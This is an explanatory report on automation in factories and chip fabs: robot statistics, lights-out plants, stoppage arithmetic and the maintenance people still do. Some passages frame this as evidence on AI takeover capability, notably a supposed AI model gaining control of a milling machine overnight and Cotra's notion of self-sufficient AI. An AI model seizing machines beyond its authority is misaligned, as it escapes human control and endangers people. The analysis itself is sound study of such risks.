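# How far machines can already act in the physical world without human labour, and what that means for AI systems

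## What it means for a machine to work without people

Automation is the use of machines to do work with little or no human effort while the work is under way. Examples include welding robots, driverless trucks and automatic power stations. An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, so it can write, calculate and send messages, but it can cut, heat or carry things only by signalling a machine to do so. What it could do physically therefore depends on which machines exist, how they receive instructions, and how long they keep going before a person has to step in.

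### From sensor to actuator

Almost every automatic machine contains a control loop. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *Control Loop*, defines the loop as sensors, a controller, actuators and the signals that pass between them. An actuator, such as a motor, a valve or a circuit breaker, turns a control signal into physical motion or force. The controller compares each measurement with a set point, the value the machine is meant to hold, and sends the actuator a correction. If something disturbs the process, the next measurement changes and the loop runs again.

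A computer-controlled milling machine shapes metal parts with a spinning cutter. A sensor measures the position of the table that holds the metal. The controller compares that position with the one the cutting program requires, and a motor moves the table to correct any difference. When the cutter meets a hard patch of steel, the table lags slightly, the sensor registers the lag and the controller drives the motor harder. This cycle repeats many times a second with nobody involved. The controller in much factory and power-plant equipment is a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches machinery. Engineers call such equipment operational technology, which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

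The loop has two important limits for unattended work. A controller can respond only to what its sensors measure, so a milling machine that cannot detect a chipped cutter will keep producing scrap until someone looks. It can also act only through its actuators, so if metal shavings pack around the part and the machine cannot clear them, better software will not remove them. Progress in AI improves the controller but does not change the sensors, the actuators or the rest of the machine.

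### Programs, people and AI models as controllers

Most industrial machinery runs on a fixed program, a list of movements and conditions that an engineer wrote in advance. A milling machine follows the same path for every part, so if a blank sits crooked in the clamp, the machine will usually cut it crooked. Fixed programs are fast and repeatable, and they work best where people have arranged the surroundings so that nothing unexpected happens.

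In teleoperation, a person watches through cameras and steers the machine continuously from a distance. In remote assistance, the machine runs itself, and a person occasionally gives advice or takes over when it gets stuck. ISO 8373, the international vocabulary standard for robotics, treats the difference between programmed and manual control as fundamental. Müller (2025) explains in *World Robotics 2025*, the statistical yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), that the standard requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy" and an industrial robot to operate according to a task program. The standard calls an arm that a person steers by joystick a "robotic device" rather than a robot.

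AI control can take two forms. In one, a neural network called a vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly. In the other, an AI model directs the machine's ordinary controller, for example by writing the cutting program for a milling machine or changing a set point. The second form needs no advance in robotics, only a connection to the machine and the authority to use it. Industry is moving in both directions. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* lists "agentic AI", meant to let robots work independently in complex surroundings, and the merging of information technology with operational technology.

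The kind of controller a machine has does not determine how much human labour it needs. A milling machine running a decades-old fixed program may work all night unattended. A teleoperated robot can work in an empty building and still need one person operating it for every hour it moves.

### Four senses of "without people"

Companies, journalists and researchers use "unmanned", "autonomous" and "fully automated" for very different situations. The milling machine can illustrate four of them.

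In the weakest sense, a machine works without people when no operator is on the floor for a shift. In the evening a machinist loads a rack of steel blanks, checks the cutters, starts the program and goes home. The machine runs until it has used all the blanks or a cutter breaks. In the morning the machinist removes the finished parts, sweeps out the shavings and loads the next rack. People still do much of the work that makes the unattended shift possible, but they do it during the day.

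Remote supervision adds a person who is on duty but away from the floor. The milling machine now has a camera and sends alarms to a control room, where one technician may watch a dozen machines. The technician can pause a cut, slow it down or switch to a spare cutter already in the machine. This keeps many runs going that would otherwise stop until morning. Work that must be done by hand, such as freeing a jammed part, still has to wait until someone arrives.

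A more demanding arrangement runs on an ordinary day without anyone touching or watching it, but needs people for maintenance and supply. A robot arm loads the blanks, a conveyor carries away the shavings, a probe measures each finished part, and the machine replaces worn cutters from its own magazine. Technicians still come to change the coolant, recalibrate the axes and replace the spindle bearings. Some of this is preventive maintenance, scheduled before anything fails. Other people deliver steel and new cutters, and an engineer sets up the cell whenever the customer wants a different part.

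In the last sense, no people work anywhere in the supply chain. Machines would replace the spindle bearings, and other machines would make those bearings, smelt the steel, mine the ore, generate the electricity and produce the chips inside the controller. Machines would also have to repair and supply all of these machines. This is a claim about an economy, so inspecting the milling machine could not confirm it. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and infrastructure that could maintain and copy themselves if all humans were gone.

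The trade term "lights-out running" means production with no people on the floor for a stated period. It doesn't specify whether people supervise remotely, load materials or make repairs, so it covers both the overnight shift and the far more automated cell. Because almost any machine can run without people for a minute but none can for a century, comparing plants requires knowing the unattended interval, which is how long a machine or plant runs before a person must physically intervene. For the overnight shift, this might be ten hours, limited by the size of the rack. Once an arm handles loading and a conveyor removes shavings, wear may limit it instead.

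This distinction raises two questions about AI, which can have very different answers. The first is what physical effects an AI system could cause through machines that already exist. Their need for human maintenance does not prevent such effects. An AI model that gains control of the milling machine for one night can use it to make or break things, because people have already kept it in working order. The second question is whether machines could sustain and expand themselves. To do so, they would have to work without people in the last of the four senses, and one missing human task can be enough to prevent that. A cell that performs every daily operation by itself still stops permanently when its bearings wear out and nothing can replace them.

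### How many robots there are

The standard source for the number of robots in the world is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's international association. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the IFR's September 2026 summary of its World Robotics 2026 yearbook, put the stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, and the IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

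China's factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, which was 59% of the world total and about nine times as many as in the United States, the second-largest market. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the electronics industry installed 96,400 of these, carmakers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, together over 70% of the Chinese total. Chinese suppliers supplied 55% of the robots installed in the country.

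China's share of the robots already at work is smaller, because other countries began earlier. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports 2,027,000 there in 2024, and Robotics & Automation News (2025) gives a world total of 4,664,000 for the same year. China therefore had 43% of the total, and installations in 2025 will have raised that share.

A separate yearbook covers service robots, which do useful tasks mostly outside manufacturing. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to federation figures reported in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Transport and logistics robots made up 117,500 of them, followed by hospitality robots and then cleaning robots. These are sales for a single year, so they cannot simply be added to the 5 million industrial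 robots in use.

The same release reported sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) for commercial and professional use. Most current uses are specialised and often depend on teleoperation. The hospitality category also includes telepresence machines, which let a person appear and speak remotely. A rising number of service robots is therefore weak evidence that human labour is no longer involved.

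### Robot density

Larger countries tend to have more robots in total, so the federation also publishes robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 employees, usually for manufacturing as a whole. The table compares the figures for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figures come from *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026). The 2025 figures come from *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur*, an account of the November 2026 release in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas.

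| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 307 | 323 |
| European Union | 231 | 240 |
| China | 166 | 193 |
| World | 132 | 152 |

Even in South Korea, manufacturers employ about nine people for each industrial robot. The world average is one robot to roughly 66 employees.

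Robot density is the ratio of robots to employees, so it depends as much on the size of the workforce as on the number of robots. Singapore ranks second with a fairly small stock of robots because it has few manufacturing workers. China has the world's largest stock but ranks only 19th because its manufacturing workforce is so large, at about 120 million people as implied by its 2024 figures. China's rank also depends on which employment data the federation uses. Demaitre quotes Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International as writing that new data from China's statistics bureau had "significantly changed" the country's density.

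Similar effects probably explain some odd changes in the table. The world average rose by 15% in a year when the stock of robots rose by 9%, so much of the remaining increase must come from a lower count of employees. South Korea's figure fell by 13%, although its factories installed 30,000 robots in 2025, close to their usual number. The fall is more likely due to a data revision than to a mass removal of robots.

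### Why counting robots does not measure automation

The federation counts only automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulators with at least three axes, meaning directions in which they can move or turn. This definition excludes the milling machine and any loading device that is built for it and takes commands from it. A general-purpose arm that stands beside the milling machine and does the same loading, but has its own control system, counts as one robot. Müller's list also excludes automated storage systems and the dedicated machines that place components on circuit boards, but the count includes robots that handle silicon wafers in chip factories.

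In *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, a review for economists of the federation's database, Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) note that the count of industrial robots also excludes conveyors, elevators and weaving machines. They conclude that the count is best understood as a proxy for automation in general. It is a poor proxy for some industries. An oil refinery uses pumps, valves and heaters, and could be highly automated without a single industrial robot.

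A wheeled robot that carries parts across a factory is a service robot in these statistics, even though it works in industry. If it has an arm on top, the arm counts as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot, so one machine appears in both yearbooks.

An arm that lifts car bodies and a small one that packs chocolates each add one to the count, as Jurkat and colleagues point out. The robot is also only about a third of the cost of a working installation. The rest goes on computers, software and surrounding equipment, and much of the useful result depends on these.

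The figure of 5 million is an estimate, since nobody checks which robots are still running. For every country except Japan, whose own association reports the stock, the federation adds up the past 12 years of installations and assumes that each robot leaves service after 12 years. The stock grew by only about 400,000 in a year with 600,000 installations, mostly because robots that reached the 12-year limit were dropped from the total. Müller notes that a pilot study in 2000 suggested a working life nearer 15 years, and that the low-cost robots of recent years may last less than five, so the estimate could be too low for older machines and too high for cheap new ones.

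For the question of human labour, the most serious gap in the statistics is that they contain nothing about how the robots run. Jurkat and colleagues describe industrial robots as "fully autonomous machines that do not require a human operator". That is accurate while the task program is running, but it leaves out the person who refills the parts tray and the technician who repairs the gripper, and the federation collects no data on either. It counts an arm that has an attendant beside it all day the same as one that runs alone all weekend.

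## How factories run unattended, and what stops them

A robot arm can run unattended all weekend only if people have set up everything around it beforehand. Parts must be where the gripper can find them, the cutters must last until Monday, and the metal shavings must have somewhere to go. Manufacturers have developed these arrangements furthest in machining, which means cutting metal parts to shape. One of the fuller descriptions of such a setup comes from FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controllers that uses its own products in its factories.

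### One casting through a machining plant

FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that opened in 2018 and machines components for the company's robots. The plant has 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. Driverless carts carry parts between steps.

**Scheduling.** In a lights-out plant, software replaces the foreman who decides which job goes on which machine. It can assign only jobs that engineers have fully described in advance, with a tested cutting program, a list of cutters and a known way of holding the part. Siemens, which sells such software, concedes on its *Lights-out factory* page that the approach is easy for one standard product on a fixed schedule and harder as the number of variants grows.

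**Loading.** Rough castings arrive jumbled in a bin. A worker would lift each one out and turn it the right way up. At Tsukuba a robot does this with an electromagnet or a suction hand, and it changes fingers to suit the casting's shape. The British plant of Mazak, another Japanese machine-tool maker, instead made the castings easier to handle. *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008) reports that engineers removed the flat faces from castings wherever they could, so that it no longer mattered which way round a casting lay, and had the machine cut the flats afterwards. For castings with slots they could not change, they added a camera and a controlled light source.

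**Fixturing** means securing the part in a clamp or holder that keeps it still under the force of the cutter. Tsukuba's robots locate the casting with a vision sensor, adjust their grip to its size and set it in the holder. Lathes, which spin the part against a cutter, are harder to automate because the jaws that grip the part must match its diameter. In 2008 Mazak still counted jaw changes among the obstacles to long unattended runs. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant, consolidated on one site in 2024, that changes the jaws automatically.

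**Cutting.** Running the controls by program is easier than replacing the machinist's other work, which includes noticing dull cutters, topping up the cutting fluid and raking out shavings. Mazak's cell therefore has duplicate cutters, and its managers had to work out how to keep the fluid topped up for weeks. They machined shafts with deep holes on a staffed lathe nearby, because shavings can pack inside the holes.

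**Finishing and inspection.** At Tsukuba a large robot holds the casting while a small one removes the sharp edges, so nobody has to clamp the part again. Robots then feed parts to a machine that measures their dimensions. FANUC lists visual inspection and screw inspection as still difficult to automate. Each dimension can be checked against a known correct value, but a person inspecting a part by eye may also notice flaws that nobody thought to list.

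Carts and a conveyor take the finished component to the robot factory next door. People evidently still work in the plant, because its sensors track temperature and humidity partly to protect staff from heatstroke.

SEISANZAI Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) describes a plant called DS3, which also makes machine tools and runs unmanned for up to 72 hours, enough to cover a weekend. This is probably the longest unattended interval that a manufacturer has documented for a whole plant of this type. DS3 automated the handling of cutting oil and shavings as well as the loading.

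### Why assembly is harder

Machining removes material from one part, while assembly brings many parts together. Every assembly station therefore needs its own supply of parts, and any of them can arrive tangled, upside down or slightly out of shape. Soft parts are harder to handle because they change shape when the gripper touches them.

The Philips shaver factory at Drachten in the Netherlands shows how a factory can get past this. For *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (2012), Markoff watched a robot arm there put three exact bends in a pair of connector wires and slip them into tiny holes, guided by overhead cameras. AutomatykaOnline's *Future-proof assembly concept for high-end shavers*, based on material from the robot supplier Omron, reports that the plant makes about 600 products and changes the mix almost daily. Philips copes by building each shaver from three main modules. Feeders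 spread out loose parts so that a camera can see them and a robot can pick them up, whatever their shape.

In other factories, people still do the awkward tasks. At a Californian solar-panel factory that Markoff also visited, robots joined the cells and sealed them under glass, while workers trimmed excess material, threaded wires and put in a few screws. Bran Ferren, a veteran roboticist, gave him two more examples from cars: wiggling a radiator into place and slipping a hose on.

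FANUC has strong commercial reasons to automate its own assembly, but it shows the same division. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* reports that robots carry out every step in building its servo amplifiers, the units that power motors. But workers share the assembly of the heavy parts of its moulding and wire-cutting machines with collaborative robots, which are built to work alongside people.

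### What the famous plants report

FANUC's robot factory is the standard example of a factory without people. Manufacturing Dive repeats the usual account that the plant builds 50 robots per 24-hour shift and reportedly runs for a month without much human input. RCR Wireless attributes the month-long run to a 2003 CNN article, so that part of the claim is over twenty years old. The output figure is also far out of date, since Packaging World's *Global Automation Leader Fanuc Announces Production of 750,000th Robot*, which FANUC supplied, gives a capacity of 11,000 robots a month, or roughly 370 a day.

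The 30-day figure is harder to confirm. *Lights-Out Automation*, in the trade magazine Assembly, puts the limit at 600 hours (25 days) and adds that people are there for routine maintenance and in case anything goes wrong. FANUC itself claims only "long hours, including nights and weekends", for machining. Tilley's *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future* reports that four workers per shift supervise one plant at Oshino. BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) quotes an earlier report that a visitor might see four people on a floor the size of a football field, so both figures may come from the same source. GE's *More Robots, More Jobs* describes an open day at which visitors turned from the robots to stare at a single worker, who seemed to be carrying cleaning or lubricating equipment.

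The figure of 25 or 30 days most likely means how long production can continue without an assembly worker touching it. Maintenance staff are in the building throughout, so the factory is not unattended. There is better evidence for machining running through nights and weekends with no operator on the floor.

Markoff visited the Philips plant and counted 128 robot arms and "several dozen workers per shift", about a tenth as many workers as at the company's plant in Zhuhai, China. Journalists usually report 128 robots and nine workers, but Tilley's figure is nine *production* workers. Later accounts describe these nine as quality inspectors; Assembly mentions only several quality specialists at the end of the line. Perhaps the nine handle shavers and the several dozen include technicians and supervisors, but none of the accounts explains the difference. Markoff's figure deserves more weight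 because it is first-hand, and a factory with dozens of people on every shift is not lights-out, even if it needs very little assembly labour. The robot count is also out of date, since the expansion Omron described would bring it to more than 200.

Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing, open since 2024, is better documented. *Factory visit at Xiaomi* (Schmidt), based on a tour of one line, reports that it makes 600 phones an hour with 220 employees, while a conventional line makes 300 with about 450. Each phone therefore takes 22 minutes of labour instead of 90. The company calls the line 81% automated. People clean camera lenses under a microscope, and technicians respond to alarms. *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) adds that workers load components into the machines that mount them on circuit boards and move finished phones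 to the packaging equipment.

The six seconds in the title of Chiang (2025), *ONE SMARTPHONE EVERY SIX SECONDS*, is the time between one finished phone and the next, not the time it takes to build one. Chiang gives a capacity of up to 10 million phones a year. One phone every six seconds comes to only 5.3 million, so the capacity figure must cover more than one line running at that pace. Chiang also reports a 99% yield, which at full capacity would still leave up to 100,000 phones a year for someone to repair or scrap.

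China's newer "dark factories" are less well documented. Shenyang Machine Tool has converted three workshops, and *市场最前沿·工厂探“新”丨老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践* (邹, 2026), a Xinhua report, describes a visit to the one that machines large parts. More than ten gantry machines, whose cutters hang from a bridge over the workpiece, run around the clock while rail-guided carts bring them parts. Before the conversion, each worker could mind only one or two machines and had to load them by hand. A manager says efficiency has risen by 50%. At night an inspector supervises remotely from a monitoring room at the side of the hall, watching spindle readings and part positions on a screen. Neither this report nor an earlier one, *探访“黑灯工厂* (武 and 洪, 2026), states how long the machines run unattended.

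武 and 洪 also visited an ore-processing plant of the steelmaker Ansteel, where robots patrol and sweep around two large grinding mills and staff control the whole process from two kilometres away. *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (闫, 2026) describes a plant of the appliance maker TCL where an "unmanned assembly line" produces an air conditioner every seven seconds. This rate does not show how many people feed and repair the line.

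| Plant | Output | People | Interval reported | What "without people" means there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, machining | Not given | Not given | Nights and weekends | No operator on the floor |
| FANUC, robot building | 11,000 robots a month (company capacity) | About four per shift at one plant | 600 hours to 30 days | No assembly workers, but maintenance staff present |
| DS3, machine tools | Not given | Not given | Up to 72 hours | No operator on the floor |
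| Philips, shavers | About 600 different products | Several dozen per shift (2012) | None | Few assembly workers |
| Xiaomi, phones | 600 an hour on one line | 220 on that line | None | Less labour per phone |
| Shenyang Machine Tool | Up 50% in efficiency | Night inspector at screens | None | Supervision from a nearby room |

None of these plants comes close to a supply chain without people. Even FANUC's plants, where robots build robots, rely on outside suppliers and on people for maintenance.

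### Attempts that failed

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a 1970s Japanese government study for an unmanned factory, where a crew of ten would do the work of about 750 people and make about 2,000 different parts. The study's stated aims included "self-diagnosis and self-reproduction". American companies tried to build similar factories in the 1980s, and many of these attempts went badly.

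IBM built a plant in Texas to assemble computer keyboards without people. According to Assembly, the project was short-lived because its fixed tooling, meaning grippers and holders shaped for one design, could not cope with variation in the product. Automation World's *Fully automated factories approach reality* (2003) instead presents the plant as a working success, "totally lights out", though its next sentence mentions engineers and technicians on site. In The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002), Steve Ward, an IBM general manager, recalls that he and his colleagues had once imagined assembling printers with nobody at all, but found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money". It paid better to redesign the product so that it was easier to assemble.

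Changes in the product also hurt Apple's Macintosh factory in Fremont, California, which opened in 1984 with machines doing over 90% of the assembly. Components soon shrank, the equipment could not adjust, and Apple closed the plant in 1992. General Motors planned to run its Vanguard axle plant in Michigan with 42 hourly workers on two shifts and nobody on the third. In tests, the plant could switch between axle designs in under ten minutes, but it never reached full lights-out running and also closed in 1992. Tom Hedberg, an engineer at NIST, told Assembly magazine that early robots were often unreliable and that engineers then had no good way to simulate a line before building it.

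Both excuses had weakened by the time Tesla set up its Model 3 line at Fremont. Tesla automated an unusually large share of the car's final assembly, fell far behind its production targets, and in 2018 put people back into much of the work. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated. In April he told CBS that the company had torn out a complex network of conveyors that did not work. On an earnings call in May he described a robot that was meant to lay fluffy fibreglass mats on battery packs but kept failing to pick them up. Tesla eventually found that the cars were no noisier without the mats and stopped fitting them. In 2012 Markoff had listed placing fibreglass panels in cars among the jobs that robots could not yet do, because it depends on touch.

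Decades before these failures, heavy automation had succeeded on a line that made one kind of product. From the early 1920s until 1958, A. O. Smith's plant in Milwaukee made a car frame every eight seconds, with 180 operators producing up to 10,000 frames a day. Making 3,000 a day by hand had taken 2,000 people. Enno de Boer of the consultancy McKinsey told Assembly that removing the last 30% of operators is "inherently expensive". A long run of identical products spreads that expense over more units, while a factory that changes models every year has to pay much of it again each time.

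American manufacturers that run machines unattended now mostly do so for only part of the day. One company described by Manufacturing Dive starts its computer-controlled machines in the last hour or two of each shift and leaves them to run overnight. In 2002 a Rhode Island firm, Evans Findings, was already running its metal presses without people from 3 p.m. to 10:30 p.m., although this supplied only about 5% of its products. Limiting the unattended hours limits the losses from a breakdown, but not always by much. Manbir Sodhi, an engineering professor, told The Wall Street Journal about a machine shop where a die broke one night while shaping an expensive alloy. The machine had no way to raise an alarm, and the damage wiped out the firm's profit for the quarter.

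### The arithmetic of stoppages

Long unattended runs are difficult even with reliable machines, because stops at individual stations add up across the line. Suppose a line has *n* stations in series, so that a stop at any station stops them all. If each station stops independently, on average once every *T* hours, the line stops *n*/*T* times an hour, or once every *T*/*n* hours. With 200 stations that each run for an average of 1,000 hours (about six weeks) between stops, the line stops every five hours on average.

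Most such stops are minor. A part sits crooked, a sensor misses it, and someone nudges it and presses restart. Engineers call this an assist, meaning a short unplanned intervention that clears a stoppage without replacing a part. Suppliers usually quote reliability as mean time between failures, the average running time between breakdowns that need repair. That figure leaves out assists, so a robot with an excellent rating may still need a person's help every shift.

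Machines can clear some stops themselves. If they clear a fraction *r*, the average time between calls for a person becomes

*M* = *T* / [*n*(1 − *r*)].

If the line in the example recovers from 95% of its stops without help, it needs a person every 100 hours on average instead of every five. Over 30 days (720 hours), it needs a person 7.2 times on average. If stops occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of running *t* hours without a call is e^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the average number of hours between calls. For 30 days this is e^(−7.2), about 0.07%, or roughly one month in 1,300.

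| Stops that machines clear themselves | Average time between calls | Average calls in 30 days | Chance of 30 days without a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 144 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 100 hours | 7.2 | 0.07% |
| 99% | 500 hours | 1.4 | 24% |
| 99.9% | 5,000 hours | 0.14 | 87% |

Without automatic recovery, each station would have to run for 144,000 hours between stops, or more than 16 years, to keep calls to an average of one every 30 days. With automatic recovery from 95% of stops, each station would have to run for 7,200 hours, or about ten months. Even at that average rate, the chance of a 30-day period without a call is only 37%.

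The formula covers random jams and faults. Worn cutters, clogged filters and empty parts trays are more predictable, so a plant can deal with them before a long run starts. But they also limit how long the run can last, even if no random fault occurs. Dave Simkin, who managed machining at Mazak's British plant, said its target of 720 hours "runs off the lips quite easily" until you consider everything that must last that long.

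Stops also tend to depend more on the number of operations than on the number of hours. Mazak's cell makes 300 large parts a month, while Xiaomi's line would make 432,000 phones in 30 days of continuous running. If a gripper drops one part in 10,000, Mazak's robot has about a 3% chance of a drop in the month, while each comparable step on the phone line would have about 43 drops. Running unattended for 30 days is therefore much harder when making small products quickly than when making heavy ones slowly.

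By the same arithmetic, FANUC's 30 days looks reasonable for one cell but very unlikely for all 13 together. If each machine runs 1,000 hours between stops and recovers by itself from 95% of them, as assumed before, a Tsukuba cell with five machine tools and five robots has a 70% chance of running for 30 days without needing a person. The chance that all 13 cells do so is about 1%.

### Buffers, spare machines and automatic recovery

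A buffer is a small store of parts between two stations. When one station stops, the next keeps working from the store, so a short stop doesn't spread along the line. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes how the company used buffers in the sheet-metal factory that makes cabinets for its robot controllers. The first building, from 2000, was the company's first attempt at full automation, and its minor stoppages could still be reduced. For the second, in 2011, engineers changed the layout and added stores and buffers to reduce waiting.

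A buffer can cover a stop only for a limited time. On a line that makes a phone every six seconds, 50 phones cover a five-minute stop, but covering an overnight jam would take about 6,000. Buffers therefore help most when a technician or the machine itself clears the stop quickly.

Splitting production into parallel lines limits the damage from a jam. Philips divided its shaver assembly among 13 independent lines of five to eight cells, so that a jam stops only one line. If each line had seven cells and each cell jammed every 100 hours on average, a single line of all 91 cells would jam after about an hour and produce around 14% of full output over an unattended eight-hour night. Thirteen separate lines would produce about 77%. In the long run, people would have to clear about the same number of jams per hour of running with either layout.

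Redundancy goes further by giving a station a twin that can take over its work. If each of the 200 stations in the earlier example had a twin, and machines failed independently, the chance that the line would keep running for 30 days would rise from 0.07% to about 78%. The plant would have to buy 400 stations instead of 200. By the end of the month, about 14 would be broken and waiting for a person, and a power cut or a bad batch of parts could still stop both twins at once.

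Automatic recovery is usually cheaper, since much of it is software. When a vision sensor at Tsukuba fails to find a part, the system repeats the step without stopping the cell. A retry works if a passing reflection caused the failure but not if the part is missing, so the first few percentage points of recovery cost much less than the last. The remaining causes of stoppages can take years to remove, as the changes in FANUC's sheet-metal plant show. FANUC added better vision and welding equipment in the second building, and further inspection of bends and welds in the third. In the renewed first building, from 2022, it replaced cables with wireless devices because the cables kept causing trouble, and installed devices that clean the dies automatically. After more than twenty years, its stated goal is to run for long hours "with minimal staff".

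### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The stops that remain after all this are, almost by definition, the ones that engineers could not automate the handling of. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the consequences for operators of process plants and other automated systems. Bainbridge argued that designers automate tasks partly because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not automate. The operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people cannot pay close attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they do not use, so they are out of practice when a rare fault occurs. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training.

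Raising the share of faults a line recovers from automatically from 95% to 99% reduces calls to a technician from one every 100 hours to one every 500. A technician on a single line might then deal with only one or two hard faults a month. According to Automation World, faults also become more unusual and harder to diagnose as machines become more autonomous, especially when two happen together.

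Experience in factories has qualified the argument in two ways. A technician who covers many machines sees rare faults more often. By 2002 Air Products, an American maker of industrial gases, had stopped keeping full-time operators at many of its small plants. One person, often at home, watched several plants and tried to restart a failed process by computer before driving to the site. Removing people can also expose problems that they used to hide. Samuel Pierson, who ran 14 moulding machines overnight at a Connecticut plastics firm, told The Wall Street Journal that workers find ways to keep a troubled machine going and never fix the cause. He preferred to find the machine broken the next morning and look for the reason.

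Capable AI weakens Bainbridge's argument more, because much of that argument concerns human attention and memory. An AI model can monitor every sensor all night without getting bored, and it does not forget repair procedures between faults. It can also work on faults nobody anticipated by comparing logs, manuals and camera images, whereas older recovery software could handle only cases an engineer had written down. Xiaomi's factory software already does a little of this. According to Huy Duc, it recalculates the pressure of a glue pump when the weather changes the glue's viscosity.

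AI cannot remove the part of the job that needs hands. The Air Products operator first tries a restart from the computer and drives to the site only if that fails. Suppose an AI model could resolve half of the 7.2 monthly calls in the earlier example remotely. The chance of 30 days without a visit would rise only from 0.07% to 2.7%. If it could resolve nine-tenths, the chance would be about 49%. The result depends on what share of faults can be fixed with a restart or a changed setting, rather than by clearing a jammed part or replacing a broken die, and manufacturers seldom publish that figure. Better sensors matter too, because no model could have helped the shop with the broken die unless someone had first installed a camera or an alarm.

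Bainbridge's problem also applies to people who supervise an AI model. A company that lets a model restart its machines may want a person to approve the riskier decisions. That person would be watching a system that is nearly always right, and would have even fewer faults to practise on than the technician did.

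## How chip factories run, and who maintains them

A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. The newest fabs use wafers 300 mm across and move and process them with very little human handling. Wafers are much easier for machines to handle than loose castings or phone parts because they all have the same shape, never arrive tangled, and travel in standard-size carriers. Chipmakers also had a reason besides wages to take people out of the process, since skin and clothing shed particles that ruin chips.

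### A wafer's route through the fab

Workers in fabs once pushed carts of wafers between machines, pressed buttons to start each one and tracked unfinished work on spreadsheets, according to an article from SEMI, the chip industry's trade and standards association. In a 300 mm fab, software and ceiling-mounted vehicles now do these jobs. The wafers travel in lots of up to 25, each inside a sealed plastic carrier called a FOUP (front-opening unified pod).

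The fab's central production software, the manufacturing execution system, holds the full list of steps for each lot. Suppose the next step is to grow a layer of oxide in a furnace. Dispatching software selects a free furnace and the waiting lot that goes first. An overhead hoist vehicle, which runs on a rail below the ceiling, collects that lot's carrier from storage, stops above the furnace and lowers the carrier onto a shelf called a load port. The port opens the carrier's door, and a robot inside the machine lifts out the wafers.

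Before the furnace starts, the software checks that the furnace has passed its latest tests, that its settings match an approved list and that engineers have cleared it for this product. The software then downloads the recipe, which sets the temperatures, gas flows and times for the step. This removes the common human error of loading the wrong recipe, since two recipe codes may differ by a single character. Afterwards a measuring machine checks the thickness of the oxide. If the reading is out of range, a well-automated fab measures again before it holds up the lot, because the first reading may be wrong.

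Making an advanced chip takes roughly a thousand steps over two or three months, on machines from many manufacturers. The factory software can command all these machines because they share standard message formats. SEMI maintains these standards, the oldest of which are SECS and GEM.

### How software corrects the process

Machines in a fab, which the industry calls tools, drift as their parts wear, so the same recipe gives slightly different results from week to week. Run-to-run control changes the recipe between lots to compensate. Suppose a tool deposits a film whose thickness in nanometres is

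*y* = *a* + *bu*,

where *u* is the deposition time in seconds, *b* is the growth rate and *a* is an offset that drifts. If the target is 100 nm, the growth rate is 2 nm per second and the offset is zero, the software sets the time to 50 seconds. One day the film measures only 96 nm, which suggests that the offset is now −4. But the measurement may itself be slightly wrong, so a common method moves the estimate only part of the way:

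new estimate = *λ* × (offset suggested by the latest lot) + (1 − *λ*) × (old estimate).

With *λ* = 0.5, the new estimate is −2, and the software raises the time to 51 seconds. If the true offset stays at −4, the next three films measure 98, 99 and 99.5 nm. A larger *λ* would correct the drift faster but would also react more to measurement errors.

The software can also use information from one step to adjust the next. If the film comes out too thick, the next tool can etch it for longer. When the adjustment is delicate, the fab may process two or three wafers first and use their results to set the recipe for the rest of the lot.

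While a tool is running, a fault detection system compares its temperatures, pressures, voltages and other readings with their normal ranges and stops the tool if something looks wrong. Assuming about 140 bytes per reading, a fab with 1,000 tools that each report 250 signals once a second would collect about 125 gigabytes of data an hour, or about a petabyte a year.

If a worn seal lets air into a vacuum chamber, these systems may detect the change in pressure and even identify the seal as the cause, but a technician has to replace it.

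### What people still do

SEMI's article describes full automation as the norm in wafer fabs and equates it with lights-out manufacturing. But Mark da Silva, then head of SEMI's smart manufacturing programme, told the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering that a factory able to operate in the dark was "not a realistic goal".

Preventive maintenance is the largest physical job that remains for people. A technician takes the tool out of production, clears any toxic gas, lets air into the vacuum chamber and opens it. The technician cleans or replaces the parts that plasma and chemicals have worn away, then closes the chamber, pumps out the air and checks for leaks. The tool then processes test wafers, and can return to production only if these have the right film thickness, few stray particles and no metal contamination.

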